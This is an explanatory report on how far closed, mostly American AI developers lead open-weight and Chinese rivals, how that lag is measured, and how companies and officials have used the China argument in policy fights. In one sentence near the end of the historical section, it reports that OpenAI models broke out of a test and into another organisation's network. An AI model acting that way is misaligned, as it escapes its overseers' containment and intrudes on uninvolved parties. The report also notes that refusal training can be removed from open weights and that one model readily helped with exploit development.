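# Keeping closed AI developers ahead as a safety strategy, and the costs of racing

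## What the lead is, who holds it and how it is measured

Some AI companies and policy advocates propose keeping closed AI developers ahead to make the arrival of very capable AI safer. The developers they have in mind are mostly American and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rivals are Chinese developers and anyone who publishes models for free download. Critics respond that the strategy gives everyone a reason to hurry. Both sides rely on the size of the lead, usually given in months. Published figures range from almost zero to fourteen months, largely because people use "the lead" to mean different things.

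### Closed and open weights

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through the developer's own service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. It could be closed or open-weight, though in practice the top models have been closed.

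Most protection against misuse comes from the service that runs a model rather than from the model itself. A closed developer can monitor what users ask for, screen requests with classifiers (programs that flag dangerous content), ban accounts, repair broken safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently removes these protections. People copy and share the files and run them on private machines that nobody monitors, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can do nothing about the copies already out. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains after release, but someone who holds the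 weights can often undo it easily.

The Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded and tested it. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because its testers left the model's refusals in place and an attacker could remove them.

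The same permanence is part of what users like. The benefits AISI lists are private hosting that sends no data back to the provider, adaptation to special tasks, a model to build on that no company can alter or discontinue, and some safety research that needs access to the weights.

### Four leads under one name

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI considers the lag important because defenders with access to the best closed systems have about that long to prepare before the same ability may circulate without safeguards.

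The US lead is the time by which the best American models, open or closed, are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States.

The safety argument for a lead depends most on how far careful developers are ahead of careless ones, and nobody measures that gap in months. People in the debate use nationality or closed weights as a stand-in for carefulness, which works only to the extent that closed American developers are the careful ones.

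The leading laboratories also have only short leads over one another. In Epoch AI's data, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about a point higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out two weeks earlier, in February 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored about a point higher than Gemini. Both differences were well within the margin of error. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the current period of AI agents, compared with every 213 days from 2022 to 2024. A company that spends three extra months on testing may well lose first place to an American competitor before any Chinese company comes close.

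The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones now largely coincides with the US lead over China. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, naming GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, testified to a US House of Representatives committee that many Chinese companies publish weights so that developers everywhere will build on them, while most top American models stay behind subscriptions and paid access. As a result, when a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, anyone can often download it.

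This overlap is fairly recent. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the American company Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models in 2023 and much of 2024, until the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. The overlap is also incomplete today. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google DeepMind published those of Gemma 4 in April 2026. The OpenAI model scored 141 on the ECI, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scored 150. In China, Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a service.

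The open-weight lag can change without the US lead changing. If an American company published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag would fall to zero, but the US lead would stay the same, at least at first. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow and the US lead would not change.

### Turning scores into months

The basic measure of an open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

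A lag of this kind measures how long ago the closed model that the follower has just matched came out, so it doesn't show when the follower will match the current leader. AISI cautions that GLM-5.2 roughly equalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, of February 2026, on one set of cyber tasks, but that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the much larger jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made in April. On a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

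Epoch AI averages the lag over time and allows for noise in the benchmark scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, it randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months under this rule, which is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher, the average lag was six months.

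The lag can also be estimated by dividing the gap in points by the frontier's rate of growth. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average over those five months, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that the frontier has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a lag of about seven months. Estimates of four, six and seven months are all defensible, though they rest on nearly the same data.

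### The current figures

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of dated findings that runs to the end of October 2026, has the newest measurements of the open-weight lag. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a late-2026 figure for the lag of Chinese models as a group.

| Comparison | Test | Period or model | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | General ability (ECI) | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
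| Chinese behind American | General ability (ECI) | Average from 2023 to late 2025 | 7 (lowest 4, highest 14) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American | Dozens of tests | Late 2026 | 6.5 | 80,000 Hours |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models | General ability; cyber | June 2026 | About 6; about 4 | CAISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
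| Open-weight behind closed | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |

The first two rows exaggerate the difference between the two lags. The seven-month average for Chinese models includes years when they were not the leading open-weight models, and the four-month figure uses the generous rule for catching up. The strongest Chinese and the strongest open-weight models are now mostly the same, so the two lags should be about equal. A lag of around six months fits most of the general measurements from 2026.

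AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. The second kind had models carry out whole attacks in simulated networks without help. In one 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. They also contain no active defenders, so neither result directly measures the ability to break into a well-guarded company.

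Some widely quoted figures for the lead measure differences in test scores rather than time. In June 2026 Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the United States six to nine months ahead, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the lead. Stanford's figure, which Caixin Global (2026) reports as 2.7%, is a difference in scores, and a small difference can go with a lag of many months when the tests are too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can train towards public tests, and Epoch AI notes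 evidence that open-weight models do worse on private ones, so most public comparisons probably understate the lead.

The size of the lag is easier to establish than whether it is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and concludes from this that it is narrowing. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to surpass the closed model that began each era of development. They find 8.5 months for the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and 4.8 or 6 months for agents, depending on which closed model counts as the first. This is a clear fall, though not quite the halving they describe. Epoch's general figure instead rose from three months for 2023–2025 to four months in early 2026. Single releases can also abruptly change how large the lag appears. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*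 (scaling01, 2026) records that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap may widen to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Export controls are US limits from 2022 and 2023 on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one, which passes on part of its ability at lower cost. Chan counts it among several ways Chinese laboratories make up for scarce computing power. The nine-month figure is a trade-press projection, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements above.

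### What release dates hide

Nearly all these figures use a model's release date, but laboratories finish training earlier, by varying amounts. GPT-4 was complete 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable.

The lag in training dates equals the lag in release dates, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If an American laboratory waits four months to release its model and a Chinese one waits one month, a six-month American lead in release dates means a nine-month lead in training dates.

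An essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that comparing released models usually understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The essay therefore adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven, but this is a personal estimate that outsiders have little means of checking. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers quite possibly have very good models that they keep private. To the extent that they do, the two-month addition should be smaller or even become a subtraction.

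Which date to use depends on the question. Preparing for misuse requires the date the weights become available, which can differ from the announcement date. Moonshot, for example, unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised the weights for the end of the month. To estimate how long American developers could pause without losing first place, we need the training dates, which companies mostly keep private.

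The argument for keeping a lead is that careful developers of closed models should stay ahead of open-weight and Chinese developers, because this gives time to test new systems and prepare defences before others have the same capabilities. The main worry is that developers who accept this argument will race to protect their lead. Racing would cut short the testing that the lead was meant to allow, and would raise the level of capability that everyone else reaches some months later.

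## How laboratories and advocates have used the China argument since 2023

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. People have used that premise to argue for opposing policies, including a federal licensing agency and freedom from regulation, tighter and looser limits on chip sales, and both restrictions on open-weight models and protection for them. The policies each speaker asked for are therefore more informative than what they said about China.

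### A pause, a licence and a supply chain (2023)

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed the pause because it would simply benefit China. He wanted the companies to meet and agree on guardrails while they continued developing their systems. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters that he did not see who could stop or whether every country would agree to stop.

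Schmidt's objection has no natural limit. It counts against a pause of any length for as long as one capable rival declines to join.

Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for more regulation. He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a federal agency that would license work on models above some level of capability and could revoke the licence. He mentioned China when warning that badly made rules could slow American industry while somebody else moved faster. He wanted the regulation to apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, but not to start-ups and open-source projects.

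Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same subcommittee in July. His first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to finished models, to preserve the United States' lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He also asked for required testing and auditing of powerful new models. The two requests fit together because limits on China's chips give American developers time, and mandatory tests make them use some of it for safety work. Anthropic has asked for some version of both ever since.

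### Superintelligence as a national project (2024)

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had since founded an AI-focused investment firm, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. He expected AI far beyond human ability within the decade and thought it would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take over the development of the most advanced systems before the decade ended. He thought a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave room to deal with safety problems.

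Altman took up the theme that July in a *Washington Post* article, *Who will control the future of AI?* He presented a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian version of AI, with no third option. He asked for better security at AI companies, a large programme to build data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. He did not ask for the licensing agency he had proposed fourteen months earlier. The same week, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta cited competition with China in defence of publishing model weights.

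In August, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, and argued that federal policy should protect America's lead in AI. But Anthropic, which had won amendments to the bill, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The commission wanted long-term contracts for the leading AI and data-centre companies and top priority for the programme in defence procurement. It was proposing a race as US policy, whereas Schmidt and Altman had treated a race as a condition that China imposed on the United States.

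### DeepSeek and two letters to the White House (early 2025)

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The investor Marc Andreessen compared it to the Soviet launch of Sputnik and also called it a gift to the world because it was open. Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years and had perhaps been on the wrong side of history about open models. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost that fitted the general fall in prices. He concluded that chip controls had become more important.

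In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, opened his company's proposal by describing the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Lehane, 2025). Anthropic (2025) opened with a forecast that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

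OpenAI's Lehane cited R1 as evidence that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Anthropic used it to argue that the government must be able to assess any powerful model quickly, foreign or domestic. Anthropic's tests had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even openly malicious ones, though the company did not think R1 itself had dangerous abilities.

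Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the American states that year and argued that China would benefit from them, because states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He asked for a voluntary federal arrangement that would give participating companies a single point of contact in government, access to classified threat intelligence, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. He cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules and acknowledged that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

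His point about enforcement applies to any American rule, including federal ones, so it is more an argument against binding regulation in general than for moving it to the federal level. Anthropic, by contrast, thought that developers should be required to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks appeared. It wanted the government to build the capacity to find that evidence first, so it asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body that later became CAISI.

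Only OpenAI made a request about copyright. Lehane wanted the government to protect the training of models on copyrighted works under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies did not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He did not estimate how much copyrighted data contributes to the American lead. In *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, Meyer (2025) reported the submission in those terms for *Fortune*. Anthropic's submission made six recommendations, by the count in Jones (2025), *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, and none of them concerned copyright or state law.

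Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale there under the existing limits. The H20 is weak at initial training but good at generating text, and developers now improve models partly by having them generate many answers and learn from them. OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed in more general terms that controls could extend to chips used for that kind of training and for running models at scale.

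OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about chip exports to countries other than China. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip sales to the middle one. OpenAI's Lehane wanted many more countries in the top tier, with no caps on computing power there, so that they would build on American systems. Anthropic wanted tighter rules for the middle tier, where buyers could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, which it considered a smuggling risk. OpenAI had a commercial reason for its position. In May it announced OpenAI for Countries, an international extension of its data-centre programme.

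Lehane also listed a ban on Chinese equipment and models "that violate user privacy and create security risks" among possible security conditions for top-tier countries. In the same document, he called the choice between open and closed AI a false one and wanted open American models available abroad. OpenAI has supported both openness in principle and limits on Chinese products ever since.

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for help with electricity. Anthropic wanted the United States to build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and warned that developers might otherwise move abroad. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked for tax credits, government guarantees and special economic zones. These measures would lower the companies' costs whatever happened in China.

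### Against regulation and against chip controls (2025)

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired a hearing on winning the AI race. He argued that the United States would beat China by innovating faster and that European-style rules would prevent this. He compared AI with the internet, which Congress had regulated lightly in the 1990s, and proposed a "sandbox" in which companies could try products under relaxed rules. That summer he also led an effort in the Senate to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate rejected the effort 99 to 1.

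According to Fortune (2025), Altman, a witness at the hearing, had written that AI's future could be bright only if an American-led version "prevails over an authoritarian one". When senators asked about requiring government approval before powerful models are released, he said it would be disastrous for the American lead. In May 2023 he had told the Senate nearly the opposite, that he wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. He mentioned the threat from China both times. Between the two hearings, OpenAI had become a much larger business and an administration hostile to regulation had taken office. Altman may also have changed his mind on the merits. His statements do not show which of these changes mattered most.

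Microsoft and Nvidia cited the same rivalry to argue against tighter export controls, and Jones notes that Anthropic's support for stronger controls put it at odds with both companies. Microsoft argued in February 2025 that the Diffusion Rule went further than necessary and would send the countries it restricted to Chinese suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that the controls on China had failed because they had spurred Chinese companies to make their own chips. The administration cancelled the Diffusion Rule that month. Anthropic had wanted Nvidia's H20 chip restricted, and the administration did this in April, but it allowed sales again in July, as Nvidia wanted.

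That same July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which gave most of the petitioners something they wanted. It favoured faster permits for data centres, encouraged open-weight models, discouraged federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules, and called for better enforcement of chip controls alongside exports of complete American AI systems to allies. Anthropic welcomed the infrastructure and testing measures but said strict export controls and transparency standards for developers were still missing. In October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House it was pleased that the plan tied the country's lead to chips, data, talent and energy.

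### Distillation as the new evidence (early 2026)

Closed laboratories could point to distillation to explain why Chinese models kept coming so close to theirs. OpenAI had raised distillation privately soon after R1 appeared. In February 2026, in a memo to the US House committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times 2026, quoting a Bloomberg report). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, presented distillation as a way around the chip controls.

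Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic asked industry, cloud companies and policymakers to act together. It also argued that the copying strengthened the case for export controls on chips. Copying on that scale takes advanced chips, it said, and much of the rapid Chinese progress that observers had taken as proof that the controls did not work came from American models.

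This reply makes the case for controls difficult to test. If Chinese models fall behind, that can be taken as evidence that the controls work, but catching up can also be attributed to distillation and used to argue for tighter controls. Testing the case would require knowing how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation, and Anthropic described that share only as significant. It also identified those responsible from its own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

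The administration soon made the same accusation. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote a memo in April about foreign distillation campaigns. According to ASIS, a professional association for security managers, he warned that these campaigns let foreign companies sell models that look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and let them deliberately remove safety protections.

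### The fight over open weights (July 2026)

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials returned to ideas they had dropped a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures the government considered in 2025. The Commerce Department thought about adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. It also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies discussed a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four measures, but some of those officials had left by 2026.

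Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models at the same time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected that released weights can't be recalled. OpenAI focused on distillation and wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, but didn't explain how it would work. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

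David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months these laboratories or their allies had come with an idea for banning open models. The *New York Times* also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

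The opposing companies organised quickly. On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter, also available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that America would lead by spreading AI through its whole economy, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. They accepted that nobody can recall released weights. A possible ban on Chinese models prompted the letter, though it never names China. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

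OpenAI was one of them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic alone among the big closed developers. The day before Huang's post, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Yet The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, again relaying the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models although it had signed. That report rests on unnamed sources, and the *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright. The reported lobbying is compatible with OpenAI's public position, because a company can defend open weights in general and still want action against Chinese developers for distillation.

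Amodei published his own answer on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do little, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression, a risk that does not depend on whether the weights are public. His second was misuse by criminals or terrorists, where he thought open weights did add risk. He treats the two separately because the first is about the US lead, while the second is largely about how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

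He asked for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought this possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders, arguing that a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

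His denial and the reports of lobbying can both be accurate. He denied seeking a ban on open-weight models "as a category", but he openly wants the government to deter distillation. Sanctions on Moonshot for distillation would serve that goal and also make it harder for Americans to use Kimi K3.

The administration drew a similar distinction. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) says it backed open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying American ones. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denied, according to TechRadar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported open-source AI but said that it "is not open season on American IP" and that sanctions and the Entity List were options. He also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios points out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own.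 The Decoder reports that officials had discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, but after the outcry they turned to making American models more competitive.

### The rival uses side by side

| Speaker | Date | Premise about China | Policy requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | April 2023 | China gains from an American pause | No pause; guardrails set by the companies |
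| Altman, OpenAI | May 2023 | Badly made rules could let China move faster | Federal licences for the most capable models |
| Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | America must protect its lead | A secure chip supply chain; testing and audits |
| US-China Commission | November 2024 | America must reach AGI before China | A government-funded race to AGI |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Chip controls slow China down | Tighter chip controls; government testing |
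| Lehane, OpenAI | March 2025 | State laws and copyright hold back only American companies | Voluntary federal scheme; relief from state law; fair use |
| Cruz | May 2025 | America wins by innovating faster | Light regulation |
| Huang, Nvidia | May 2025 | Controls push China to make its own chips | Looser chip sales |
| Signatories of the Microsoft letter | July 2026 | Restrictions drive innovation overseas (China unnamed) | No premature limits on open weights |
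| Amodei, Anthropic | July 2026 | China cannot overtake without American chips | No chip sales; action on distillation; mandatory testing |
| Bessent | July 2026 | Chinese companies steal through distillation | Possible sanctions; equal standards |

Most speakers asked for something that would help their own business. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) describes the signatories' motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and wants customers other than the big laboratories, which are designing their own chips. Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, gets cheaper models and more control over them. OpenAI may fear government control over which models a company can offer. The two closed laboratories face price pressure from Chinese models, and both were planning to sell shares to the public. Christopher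 Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with the security argument added on.

Such an interest is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false. Nvidia would profit from chip sales to China whether or not controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Positions that go against the speaker's own interest are stronger evidence of sincere belief, and there are a few. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it has repeatedly asked for mandatory tests that would apply to its own models, although a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. In 2026 it supported a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.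 Even this was a change for OpenAI, which sixteen months earlier had wanted Washington to override state rules on frontier models.

Anthropic's warnings may also have lost it customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and critics quoted in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) partly blamed the company. A *Financial Times* analysis found that five in every thousand words in Anthropic's public statements that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times OpenAI's rate. The frequency of these words cannot show that the statements caused the order.

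In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) used the China argument against the restriction. They complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable" handling of advanced American models gave buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. In the same letter, they also insisted that the federal government could not be passive about abilities like those OpenAI's models had shown in July, when they broke out of a test and into another organisation's network.

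## The case for keeping responsible closed developers ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument for keeping a lead. The paper discusses where AI competition between the United States and China might stand in 2028, and it came out in May, two months before the dispute over Kimi K3 and open weights. Dario Amodei had been developing most of its ideas in essays since 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed something similar that year.

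### Five premises

Neither Anthropic nor the two essayists set the argument out as a list, but their writings support five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, writes that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If companies in every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.
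2. Who builds it first affects how people use it. Anthropic thinks a good outcome "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first", because political systems shape the rules for a technology.
3. The present leaders are more careful than their pursuers. Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers now worry about safety, but finds that this "has not translated into safety practices on par with labs in the US".
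4. A wide lead gives time for testing and defence, and a narrow one removes it. With a lead of two months, Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, "we have no margin at all for safety".
5. The United States can keep its lead by means other than haste. Anthropic describes the task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage", chiefly by keeping American chips and the outputs of American models away from Chinese laboratories.

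If all five are true, governments should help careful closed developers stay well ahead, and those developers should use the time for safety.

If powerful AI is inevitable, it matters who has it first, and the current leaders are the careful ones, then the leaders should race. The argument avoids this conclusion only if its last two premises also hold, namely that a lead gives developers time for safety work and that they can get one without racing.

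Despite the claim of inevitability, Amodei thinks the United States can delay China, because he considers chips the greatest bottleneck and believes China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity. He expects powerful AI to arrive within those years, so the delay only has to last until then. If powerful AI took fifteen years instead, China might have its own chips by then and the delay would achieve much less. Amodei says he would oppose chip sales to China even on a longer timeline, since China is determined to build its own chip industry either way.

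Anthropic cares who is first mainly for political reasons. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and the company fears that AI could do that work instead. It also expects AI to change the military balance. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Preventing accidents and misuse is a separate reason for wanting a lead, but a lead helps with this only if developers give some of it up by going more slowly, which would reduce any military advantage.

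Amodei thinks the leaders could be dangerous too. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies. He wants firm legal limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead today and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028. Most measurements from 2026 support a lag of about six months, so the possible lead would be two to four times as long.

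In the paper's first scenario, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and made distillation much harder. All the leading laboratories are American. In 2028, one of them releases a model that is as big a jump as Claude Mythos Preview was in 2026, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to agree on rules and fix weaknesses in their computer systems. More countries adopt American AI, which gives the United States more influence over the rules everyone follows.

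In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, because their developers still smuggle chips, rent American ones abroad and distil American models. China puts these slightly weaker models to work faster than America does, in its economy, its army and its hacking units. It also sells cheap AI services abroad that run on older chips. Anthropic warned of China "even overtaking America" when it announced the paper, but the scenario doesn't go that far.

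The gap in the bad scenario is therefore about as large as today's. Anthropic is asking for a much bigger lead than the United States has now, arguing that a few months will matter more when models are more capable.

Anthropic bases its confidence in a lead of 12 or 24 months on chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with stricter export controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. More chips also let a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods, which should widen the gap further. But Anthropic does not show how these ratios translate into months. Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of American ones despite several years of controls, so whether the target can be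 reached depends on how much of their progress came from smuggling, rented chips and distillation.

Anthropic also argues that when Chinese models are nearly as capable as American ones, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate in case they fall behind. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no example of an American laboratory cutting its tests because of a Chinese rival. American laboratories also compete with one another, and a longer lead over China would not reduce that pressure. Amodei's answer is that a common legal framework should govern competition among companies within the democracies. A lead over China can therefore reduce the pressure to hurry only if there is also regulation at home.

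### Bargaining from ahead

Anthropic supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts and thinks these talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In the first scenario it describes, the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

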